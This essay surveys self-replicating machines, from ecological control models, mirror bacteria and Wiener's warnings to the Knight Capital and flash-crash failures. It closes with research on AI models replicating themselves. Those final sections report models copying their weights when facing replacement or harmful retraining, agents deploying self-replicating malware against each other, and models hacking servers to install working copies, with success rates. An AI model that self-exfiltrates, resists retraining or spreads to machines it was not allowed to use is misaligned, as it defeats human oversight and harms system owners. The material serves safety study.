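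This seems wrong at first, because exponential growth eventually overtakes linear growth. A standard model from ecology shows when the claim is true. Suppose each predator searches a share *a* of the territory per year while it is looking for prey, and needs a time *h* to dismantle each unit it finds. If there are *N* prey growing at a rate *r*, they decline when the number of predators *P* is large enough:

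*P* > *r*/*a* + *rhN*

Here *r*/*a* is the number of predators that must be searching, which does not depend on the number of prey. The number busy dismantling prey is *rhN*, which rises with the number of prey, as in Freitas's formula for defensive fleets. If dismantling is very quick, *rhN* stays small for a long time and a steady supply of predators can catch up.

Predators must start early as well as destroy prey quickly. If prey double every year, and each predator searches 1% of the territory in a year and takes a day to dismantle a unit, holding 1,000 prey steady requires 69 predators searching and about two dismantling. A factory that makes 100 predators a year would pass this level after about nine months, even allowing for the prey's growth, and the prey would then decline. But if there are already a million prey when the first predator arrives, dismantling alone requires 1,900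 predators, and that number doubles every year, so the factory never catches up.

The 69 searchers are still needed when only ten prey are left. People would have to keep paying for the whole search while it found almost nothing, and if they stopped too soon, the survivors would multiply again.

Predators that copy themselves could keep pace with the prey. In Lotka and Volterra's equations from the 1920s, predators multiply by consuming prey and die off when prey become scarce, so the two populations rise and fall in cycles. The number of prey averages *m*/(*ab*) over a full cycle, where *m* is the rate at which predators wear out, *a* is the rate at which each predator catches prey, per unit of prey present, and *b* is the number of new predators built from each unit of prey caught. Better predators reduce this average but never bring it to zero, because they run short of prey before they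 have found the last one. In a small population, chance might still wipe out the prey when their numbers are low.

Self-copying predators would also be a second population for people to control, as Welchia was when it spread to remove the Blaster worm. If copying errors altered some of the prey, a predator that attacks only one kind of machine could fail to recognise them, and they would multiply without competition from the original type it had destroyed.

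### Living replicators and their enemies

Freitas and Merkle object that none of this is new. People have always lived with insects, bacteria and viruses, and they depend on replicators for nearly all their food. Yeast makes bread and beer, and engineered bacteria have produced human insulin since 1982. They conclude that humanity has managed the risks successfully and should continue to. They want the law to prohibit unsafe artificial replicators, and they argue that the defences people use against harmful organisms all have mechanical equivalents that should work at least as well.

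They are right that replication alone does not make something uncontrollable. Bacteria can multiply as fast as Drexler's imagined replicator, yet they have not buried the Earth. But human control is only part of the reason. Bacteria run out of food, viruses infect them, and other microbes eat them. Crops and farm animals have pests and diseases, and many would do badly without a farmer. These enemies and limits keep *R* near or below 1 without human intervention. People have seldom succeeded when they had to eliminate a natural replicator themselves. Smallpox is the only human disease they have eradicated, and it was an unusually favourable case because it infected only humans, caused visible symptoms and could be prevented with an effective vaccine.

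An artificial replicator might not have any natural enemies. A self-replicating factory on the Moon would have no predators, and the only enemies of computer worms are the programs that people write to remove them. People would have to invent mechanical versions of vaccines and immune systems, and a fast replicator would leave little time to do so.

Mirror bacteria are a possible living example. Many of the molecules of life come in mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known organisms build their proteins mainly from one form and their DNA from one form, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Adamala and colleagues argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that such a bacterium could escape much of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. Viruses that infect bacteria have to fit their hosts' molecules, so they probably couldn't infect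 it. Microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it, and immune systems might largely fail to detect it.

A mirror bacterium would probably grow more slowly than ordinary bacteria, because much of the food they live on has the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think there could be enough of them for mirror bacteria to spread through soil, water and living bodies. Even slow-growing bacteria could spread if almost nothing killed them, because *R* depends on how long a copy survives as well as on how fast it reproduces. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists, some of whom had worked towards making one, recommend that nobody should unless new evidence shows that it would be safe.

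## What goes wrong when a fixed program decides what to make and when to stop

People can rarely call back a replicator once it has spread, so a lot depends on what its program decides. In ordinary automation a machine carries out decisions, but under delegation it also makes them, such as what to build, where to build it and when to stop. A fixed program makes these decisions by rules someone wrote in advance, and it can follow them exactly and still produce something nobody wanted.

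### Decisions for a factory on the Moon

The lunar factories of the 1980 NASA study would have worked for long periods with nobody nearby, so Freitas and Gilbreath leave many decisions to them. The machines would look for their own raw materials and use what they found to decide whether to build duplicates. They would work out how much power they needed, build the power supply, repair one another and judge when a machine had reached the end of its useful life. They would also have to detect when a nearby machine was disrupting the rest, and resist corrupt commands from inside or outside the population.

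Somebody has to turn each of these decisions into a rule before the factory leaves Earth. The study doesn't specify the rules, so the ones in this table are only illustrations.

| Decision | A possible rule | A situation in which it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where to mine | Dig the nearest soil that contains enough iron | The nearest soil supports a neighbouring factory |
| When to build a duplicate | Build one when orders exceed output | Forty factories respond to the same unfilled order |
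| When to add solar cells | Add them when power runs short | A damaged cable is wasting the power |
| When to scrap a machine | Scrap it when its output falls by a fifth | The machine is sound, but the ore has become poorer |
| Which commands to obey | Ignore any command without the current code | People on Earth have lost the code and need to stop the factory |

Each of these rules is reasonable and would probably work for years, but each leaves out a circumstance that its author took for granted or never thought of.

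The rule about duplicates works for a single factory but fails when many follow it at once. Suppose orders exceed output by 100 tons a year, and one new factory would fill the gap. If 40 factories detect this shortage and follow the rule, they start 40 new factories. Each takes a year to build, so the shortage lasts until all 40 are finished. The rule's author, thinking of a single factory, had no reason to mention sharing out the work.

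The NASA design lets people override the factory's controls from outside at any time, but the machines are also supposed to reject corrupt commands from outside. They therefore need a way to tell a genuine override from a false one, and somebody has to write that test in advance.

The best rule can also change from place to place. Freitas and Gilbreath compare replicating machines with plants and animals, which multiply in very different ways. A large, rich site might favour many small "seeds" that mature early, while scattered pockets of ore might favour a few well-developed offspring that can search for resources. A program written for the rich site would waste most of its seeds once the machines spread to poorer ground. The study also lists several possible grounds for switching a machine off, and each would retire different machines. They include the machine's age, the end of its reproductive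 life, the amount of work it has done, the exhaustion of local resources and the detection of a fault.

Every copy inherits the same rules, and as the copies spread they encounter more situations. Suppose a factory has one chance in a thousand each year of encountering a situation that its rules handle badly. Engineers who tested one prototype for ten years would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a thousand factories together would encounter such a situation about once a year.

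The decision about what to make can go wrong in the same way. Freitas and Gilbreath describe Edward Moore's 1956 proposal for artificial "plants", machines that would live in the sea, build copies of themselves from the materials in it and swim to a factory for harvesting. The plants could extract gold, but Freitas and Gilbreath point out that they would multiply exponentially and soon produce so much that gold would be worth very little. Every plant would still be making good gold, as instructed. But their owner wanted something valuable, and gold was a reasonable substitute for that only until the plants' output lowered its price. Freitas and Gilbreath considered fresh water a better choice.

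Adding rules doesn't necessarily help. The physicist Freeman Dyson observed that self-replicating machines might become so numerous that they collided, leaving wrecks on the seabed and along the coast. Machines could dismantle the wrecks for parts, but they would first have to decide which machines were dead and who owned them.

The NASA team knew it couldn't foresee every disturbance, so it proposed giving the factories goals and some problem-solving ability so that they could restore themselves to working order. But a machine can take a goal too literally. The team imagined a literal-minded driver who is told to take a bulldozer into the parking lot and does so whether or not the lot is full of cars. The team wanted machines to do what is good for people even when people have forgotten to specify it, and concluded that this would require common sense, intelligence and consciousness. It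 admitted that it barely understood what these were, let alone how to put them into a robot.

### What a maker passes on

In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann argued that machines above a minimum level of complexity can reproduce, or even build machines more complicated than themselves. He thought that simpler machines can probably make only things less complicated than themselves. This fits common experience, since a machine tool is usually more complicated than the parts it makes.

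This is possible because the general constructor in his scheme builds whatever a description specifies. A longer description can specify a larger machine without any change to the constructor. The extra complexity comes from the description, so the constructor doesn't have to invent or understand anything. A machine above the threshold could therefore make very elaborate things without being able to judge whether they were worth making.

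*Von Neumann and Natural Selection* adds that von Neumann considered mere self-copying trivial, because crystals do it. On this reading, his threshold is the point where machines can evolve, because they pass on a stored description that can change. An artificial replicator may be well below that threshold. A computer worm that can copy itself but cannot build anything else can still spread out of control.

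Von Neumann also described a machine that reproduces and does useful work by building another machine, *F*. Its description covers both *F* and the reproducing machinery, *D*. If an error changes the part of the description that specifies *F*, the machine builds a different product, *F*′, but it and its offspring still reproduce. Von Neumann compared this to a mutation that doesn't kill the organism.

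Reproduction tests only part of a self-replicating factory's design. A lunar factory with a serious fault in its reproducing machinery leaves no working offspring, so the fault disappears with it. But a factory with a fault in the design of its oxygen tanks can go on building factories that reproduce properly but make bad tanks. Mistakes about what to make can therefore persist from one generation to the next, whether they came from a copying error or from the original designer.

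In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book about cybernetics and religion, Wiener called the inventor of a game-playing machine a "limited creator" and asked whether any creator can play a real game against his own creature. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, whom God created. Wiener thought that such a contest would be pointless if God were all-powerful, and that God could lose if the contest were real.

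Human inventors could certainly lose. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener reports that such programs could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. In the simplest version, a program gives each possible move a score:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

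Each *x* measures some feature of the position, such as the advantage in pieces or the freedom to move, and each *w* is the weight the program gives that feature. The program chooses the legal move with the highest score. To learn, it reviews earlier games and looks for the weights that best fit the ones it won. The programmer chooses the features and the method for adjusting the weights, but the final weights depend on the games. The programmer may not know these weights without looking at them, and even then may not see what they imply.

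These programs also used the same strategy throughout the game. It worked well while the board was full, but near the end, when few pieces remained and the task was to manoeuvre into position, they were clumsy at finishing off an opponent they had already beaten. A replicating factory could have the same problem. A rule for growing quickly may be right while the site is nearly empty and wrong once it is full, so the program needs some way to detect when its situation has changed.

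### Wiener's warning

Wiener published the 1960 article in the journal *Science*, partly to attack the idea that people can always control a machine because they made it. His argument has four steps:

1. Machines can carry out a task faster than people can understand how they are doing it. People may be able to understand any machine eventually, but by then it may have finished.
2. To prevent harm, people need information as well as a switch. They have to know that something is going wrong while there is still time to stop it.
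3. A machine pursues the purpose that people have given it, which may leave out things they took for granted.
4. If people can't intervene in time, they therefore have to get the purpose right before they start the machine.

Wiener illustrated the second step with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but he can no longer sense his position from them. He falls over because he doesn't know that he needs to correct his balance. Similarly, the owner of a machine with a working off switch may not know that he needs to use it.

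Wiener also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away. The broom keeps fetching water until the boy is about to drown, and only the master's return saves him. A spell could have stopped the broom, but Wiener pointed out that the boy might have drowned while looking for it in the master's library. In Goethe's poem, the best-known version of the story, the boy splits the broom with an axe, and both halves fetch water.

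Wiener's example from industry is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machinery works and he can switch it off whenever he likes, but he doesn't know that nobody is buying the bottles, and the program has no rule about sales.

Replication would make this delay much more expensive. A factory with constant output makes six months' worth of unwanted bottles in six months. Suppose instead that the factory also builds copies of itself, so that total output doubles every two months. If output is *b* bottles a month when demand ends, the number of unwanted bottles after a delay *D* is

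*b* × (*T*/ln 2) × (2^(*D*/*T*) − 1)

where *T* is the doubling time. With *T* at two months and *D* at six, the owner gets about 20 months' worth of bottles at the original rate. He also has eight times as many factories to switch off.

Wiener illustrated the danger with stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. An official from his son's workplace then arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son, and that the company is offering £200 as consolation. To make the wish safe, the man would have had to rule out every unacceptable way of getting the money, and he had no reason to think of this one. Wiener feared something similar from machines that learned to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, a machine might win on points with a strategy that destroyed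 the country.

Wiener concluded that people who can't interfere with a machine must make sure they have given it the goal they actually want, not just a "colorful imitation" of it. The condition about interference matters because someone who can watch a machine and correct it can start with a rough instruction and improve it, as people do with new employees. Replicators tend to remove that opportunity because they keep copying the instruction while people are finding out what is wrong with it.

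The checkers programs impressed Wiener, and much of his article is about machines that learn. But the last two steps don't depend on learning, since the bottle factory could run on a timer.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the main passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, apart from an occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

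This answers part of Wiener's article well. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to slaves, arguing that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together, and had mentioned Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate people. Arthur Samuel was right that nothing about the programs of 1960 suggested a wish to dominate anyone. His own program had beaten him at checkers because he had written it to improve at the game.

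The bottle factory makes too many bottles because somebody told it to make as many as possible, and it doesn't need a will to do so. A machine that faithfully carries out its programmer's stated intentions leaves out whatever the programmer forgot to state, which is what worried Wiener.

Samuel accepts that some of a program's intentions follow from other intentions, which also means that the programmer may not know all of them. The consequences of a rule are in a sense already in the rule, just as every theorem is in the axioms, but someone can write the rule without knowing them. Samuel wrote the method his program used to adjust its weights, but he didn't choose the weights it used to beat him.

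His exception for malfunctions is reasonable for one computer in a laboratory but less so for a large population, where even rare faults occur regularly and offspring can inherit them. The Avida programs that stopped copying themselves when Charles Ofria tested them were doing something no programmer had specified.

Samuel held to his view in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and said that some problems ought, in all justice, to be delegated to machines. In his comments on *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel praised the paper as level-headed, unlike Wiener's 1960 article, because Wiener had seen no great harm in computers when he wrote it.

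Samuel and Wiener were partly answering different questions. Samuel explained where a machine's behaviour comes from, while Wiener asked whether people could foresee it and correct it in time. Samuel's reply offers little reassurance on Wiener's question. It may even give more cause for worry, because a machine with no will of its own cannot decide to stop when its instructions have become absurd.

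### Too few responses

A program may also fail because it has too few possible actions, however well it chooses among them. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby expressed this idea mathematically in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

Suppose a factory can suffer ten kinds of fault, each needing a different response, but its controller can only restart a machine, slow it down or call for a spare part. Even if the controller chooses perfectly and acts instantly, it can respond correctly to at most three of the ten.

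Ashby's law covers the more general case in which a controller can't get exactly the result it wants but tries to keep results within a narrow range. Assume that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. With ten disturbances and three responses, the controller has to use at least one response for four or more of the disturbances, because three responses used three times each cover only nine. Those four disturbances lead to four different outcomes. So the controller can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than four, whatever it does. In general,

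number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

To hold the outcome completely steady against ten such disturbances, the controller needs ten responses. In Ashby's phrase, only variety can destroy variety.

A million factories running copies of the same program all have the same three responses and can't handle the same seven faults. If these faults occur at different times, factories fail steadily, a few at a time, but a fault that affects every site at once, as a solar storm might, makes them all fail together. In an industry with a million different owners, a few might have prepared for it.

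The law is easy to misuse because it assumes that different disturbances need different responses, and often they don't. Shutting down may be an adequate response to overheating, a jam and a broken conveyor, if stopping the factory is acceptable. A designer can also keep disturbances out. A robot in a closed hall with a level floor encounters far fewer of them than one on open ground, which is partly why simple programs work so well in ordinary factories. A replicator that spreads into new places loses this advantage.

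A controller with enough responses must also recognise which disturbance it faces, which is Wiener's point about information, and someone must have anticipated that disturbance. In the discussion after von Neumann's 1948 lecture, a participant named Weiss argued that a machine can correct errors only if its builders have allowed for them. He doubted that anyone could conceive of a mechanism with a correction for every accident that a nervous system survives. Von Neumann replied that nearly all well-planned machines correct some of their own errors, but only "within certain limited areas".

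### Knight Capital

The following two cases are useful because investigators established in detail what happened when simple rules acted faster than their owners could follow. People installed and started all the programs, and none of the programs copied itself.

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out the causes in an order in October 2013.

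Knight used an automated system that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old function in the system, called Power Peg, was meant to keep sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. If Power Peg had been turned on after that, it would have kept sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

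In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The new code was supposed to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a marker in an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. When trading began on 1 August, orders with the flag arrived at all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which began sending orders without counting how many had gone through.

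Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, or nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold but didn't own.

The missing counter resembles the missing count of generations in the lunar factory, where each factory builds three replicas and the population never stops growing. Both programs carry out each step correctly and lack only the rule that ends the process. This fault is easy to overlook because each action looks normal on its own. Each of Knight's unwanted trades, for example, was an ordinary purchase or sale.

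The case also fits Wiener's argument about information. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that would block orders. The final positions were more than 3,000 times the limit.

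When Knight's engineers did respond, they made things worse. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, so the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. Like the apprentice with his axe, they could change the system but misunderstood what was wrong with it.

Knight's program had no rule that distinguished a sensible number of trades from four million, and at 1,500 trades a second people had very little time to add one. The people around the program also failed. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, and a second technician or a working limit could have prevented most of the loss. Knight could at least end the problem by stopping eight servers that it owned and could find.

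### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, which had already fallen by about 4%, dropped another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. That September, the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint report on the crash.

According to the joint report, a large investor decided at 2:32 p.m. on 6 May to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The investor used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale was taking. The sale took 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same investor had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs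 that did consider price and time.

The rule treated high volume as a sign of plenty of buyers, which is usually sensible. But that afternoon many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They began passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. Volume was high even though few buyers were keeping what they bought, so the selling program sped up.

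A small model shows how a rule like this can feed itself. Let *V* be the volume that would have occurred anyway in a minute, and suppose that each contract the program sells leads other traders to pass it on *k* more times. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

*S*′ = 0.09 × (*V* + (1 + *k*)*S*)

If *k* is zero, sales settle at about 10% of *V*. If *k* is 5, they settle at about 20%. At *k* = 10 they would settle only at nine times *V*, and above about 10.1 they keep growing every minute. The rule is the same in each case, and whether it is safe depends on how other traders respond. This threshold is much like that of a reproduction number, with sales in place of copies. The real market was more complicated, since many other people were also selling that day.

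CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, disputed that the selling program was the main cause, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of that day's volume. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders he meant to cancel, a practice that prosecutors said had contributed to the crash. This makes it harder to say how much damage the 9% rule did by itself, but it supports the narrower point that the rule was safe only under conditions its user didn't control.

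Another simple rule helped to end the crash. Unlike the selling program, it took account of the price, which was what mattered. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's computers detected that further trades would push the price down too far and paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. In that time some of the selling pressure eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. People could not have stepped in quickly enough to do the same.

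In the market for individual shares, pauses had the opposite effect. Many trading firms had programmed their computers to stop trading when prices moved sharply, in case the data were wrong or the risk too great. The rule was prudent for each firm, but when many stopped together, some shares had almost no offers to buy or sell besides "stub quotes", which firms post at absurd prices only because they are required to quote a price. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those a few moments earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

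So even the decision to stop, which seems the safest one to leave to a simple program, can do harm when many programs make it together. An obvious remedy is to add a supervising machine, which von Neumann had considered in his reply to Weiss. He said it is always possible to build a second machine that watches the first and perhaps corrects its errors. But nothing checks the second machine, and adding a third or a fourth still leaves the last one unchecked.

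## AI models that copy themselves and adapt to new machines

A replicator with a fixed program probably has too few responses to cope with surroundings its author never considered. One reassuring argument is that only intelligent replicators are dangerous, because any other kind will eventually reach a machine it can't use and stop there.

Self-replicating programs can cause widespread disruption without adapting to new machines. The Slammer and Morris worms did so even though each attacked only one or two kinds of system, because people had already connected large numbers of machines that ran the same software and had the same flaws. A program that cannot adapt stops spreading when it runs out of such machines, but it may have done its damage by then.

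Worms have usually needed people to adapt them to new kinds of machine. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of the Mirai botnet, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Mirai ran on devices with many different chips, but somebody had to rework it for each one. AI can help with this work without making the worm itself more complex. In a 2025 pilot survey for GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the chance of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they supposed that AI had made elite attack-writing skills widely available.

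A dangerous replicator does not need intelligence of its own, but intelligence would let it spread further. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "encoded logic", attacks written in advance, from "generated logic", attacks that an AI model works out after examining its target. The difference matters most for patching. Suppose a worm has a reproduction number of 4, so that protecting more than 75% of hosts would stop it. If it relies on one flaw, and owners have fixed that flaw on 90% of hosts, it dies out. If a model can instead use any of five flaws, each fixed on 90% of hosts independently of the others, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of hosts have all five fixes, and the worm keeps spreading. In practice, more than 59% of hosts would have all five, because careless owners tend to miss several fixes at once.

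### Four stages of replication

To replicate on its own, an AI model has to get through four stages:

1. It reaches another computer and gains the right to run programs there.
2. It moves its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the supporting software to that computer.
3. It gets the copy running.
4. The copy does the same to a further computer.

The second stage is much harder for a model than for an ordinary worm. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 27 gigabytes, about 70 million times the size of Slammer. Sending it takes under four minutes over a fast link of one gigabit per second, but three hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second.

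A replicator can avoid sending the weights, but then it depends on somebody else for them. It could download a public model or use one already on the victim's computer. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, describes a prototype from the security company Dreadnode that uses a model already on the computer. An agent could also copy only the few text files that define its behaviour and rely on an outside model to run. The essay *Personality self-replicators* argues that such agents could be as hard to shut down as computer viruses. They would be much easier to copy than agents that carry their weights, but a company that supplied the model could cut them off, much as Earth could stop shipping microchips to a lunar factory. That would work only if the company could recognise the agents and they couldn't switch to another supplier.

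An ordinary worm can mostly skip the third stage, because its code runs as soon as it arrives on the right kind of machine. A model needs software that suits the new machine's chip and memory. Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* notes that human programmers can spend hours on errors at this stage.

A model that completes each of the four stages 80% of the time will complete all four in only 41% of attempts. But a low success rate doesn't prevent growth if a copy can keep trying. Its reproduction number is the number of attempts it makes before someone removes it, multiplied by the share that succeed. At a 6% success rate, 17 attempts bring that number above 1.

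### Whether models try to replicate

Most experiments measure how often a model succeeds in copying itself when researchers tell it to. There is less evidence about whether a model would try without being told.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier findings on whether language models try to copy themselves. Zhang and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one that built the budding robots) gave models access to a computer cluster and put them under operational pressure. More than half tried to replicate. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

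Anthropic saw something similar when it tested its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* quotes Anthropic's safety report, which describes a few cases where the model took fictional opportunities to copy its weights to outside servers. It generally did this when it was about to undergo clearly harmful retraining and the outside service was set up to handle such a situation safely. Anthropic was not acutely concerned, because the behaviour appeared only in exceptional circumstances.

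A conflict between ordinary tasks can also lead to replication. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of one Claude model had to move the same shared program into a different programming language. Their goals conflicted, and they deployed self-replicating malware against one another. The malware copied itself rather than the models, but nobody had asked the agents to make a self-replicating program. They made it to pursue an unrelated goal.

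These are constructed situations, so they don't show how often a model in normal use would try to copy itself. A population of copies could also start without the model being inclined to copy itself, because a person could give the instruction and each copy could pass it on. The original prompt would then work like the description in von Neumann's scheme, since each copy would both follow it and duplicate it.

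Many models are trained to refuse such instructions, but this training offers little protection once the weights are public. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that almost any method found online for removing a model's safeguards works. Selection would also favour compliant copies, since a copy that refuses makes no more copies.

### The first tests, in 2025

In *RepliBench*, Black and colleagues (2025) separately tested the abilities a model needs to replicate itself. Their 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, covered obtaining money and computers, getting model weights out of a company's systems, installing copies elsewhere, and keeping those copies running for a long time. They concluded that the five leading models they tested were not a credible threat but were improving quickly.

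Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, according to Air and colleagues' summary. The scoring was generous because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has about an even chance of passing. This scoring is reasonable if a replicator can fail unnoticed and try again, but not if its first failure alerts the owner.

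Models were good at dealing with companies that rent out computers, but weaker at installing copies and keeping access to them. In one difficult task, an agent had to copy itself across a network, and the copy had to do the same. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which reported the results, cautions that a model could pass every task separately and still be unable to complete the whole sequence.

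The same year, Pan and colleagues in Shanghai reached a more alarming conclusion. According to *Self-replication AI already can do it*, a summary of their work posted on the forum LessWrong, agents based on many open models could copy themselves to other devices and start the copies. Air and colleagues report a 70% success rate for one of these models, Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights.

The two teams tested different things. Pan and colleagues gave the agent access to the target computer, so it didn't have to break in, earn money or stay hidden. An earlier paper by the same team reported success rates of 50% and 90% for two models. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of that earlier paper, notes that the models copied themselves to a separate file system and did not meet METR's standard for autonomous replication. But it accepts that the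 agents moved their weights and software, and changed approach when something went wrong.

### Breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues, at the safety group Palisade Research, combined the stages in May 2026. In a single prompt, they instructed an agent to break into a server, obtain login details and install a working copy of a model there. The target ran a web application with one easily exploited flaw and had no other defences. A run succeeded if the installed copy answered requests.

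The table gives the results for the first target. The last column leaves out the runs in which the model refused.

| Model doing the work | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
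| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than themselves because their own weights stay on their companies' servers. The 81% success rate therefore shows how well a strong model can install a weaker one. If the installed Qwen model then tried to copy itself, it would succeed at its own lower rate.

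The Qwen models were able to copy themselves because anyone can download their weights. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, but the second agent it gave the copying to found the model files in only 26% of those runs.

Newer models generally did better. Qwen3.6-35B is the same size as its predecessor but gained full control of the target in 81% of attempts, up from 36%. It also made four working copies while the older model made none, but there were so few runs that this difference could be due to chance.

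The team then tested whether copies could make further copies. They saved machines that agents had set up and started new runs from them, against targets with different flaws. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of second-generation runs and 6% of third-generation runs. These rates again exclude refusals.

In a separate demonstration, the team started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented computer in Canada. It copied itself to a computer in the United States. That copy then copied itself to a computer in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. Each step used a different flaw, and nobody intervened. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy could still continue. The software therefore passed the NASA team's Fertility Test, although the researchers had rented suitable machines for it and arranged for each copy to find the next target.

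At 54 minutes per step, a population with unlimited targets could double in under an hour. Suitable targets would be much scarcer in practice, because every machine in the chain had a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less impressive results against even moderate monitoring.

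Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned in the same article that a rogue AI may soon be impossible to shut down because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. His team's results support the narrower claim that open models can already chain copies together when the targets are easy and have the right hardware. They don't show that a model could find thousands of such targets or keep control of them while people tried to remove it.

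Companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules even as models' measured ability to replicate has risen. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy at first made autonomous replication a threshold for stricter safeguards. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

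### A worm that plans its own attacks

A month later, Guan and colleagues tested how well a worm could spread through a varied network. They built 33 virtual hosts, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small household devices, and gave them security flaws that are common in real company networks. The worm used an open model small enough to run on a single graphics chip. The team ran it 15 times for seven days each, with no human help.

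On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained high-level access to 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The paper says the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of the 33 hosts is 70%. The 73.8% figure comes from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.

*Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) puts the success rate of a complete attack at about 37%. The worm still took over most of the network because, unlike Slammer, it could learn from a failed attempt and try another approach.

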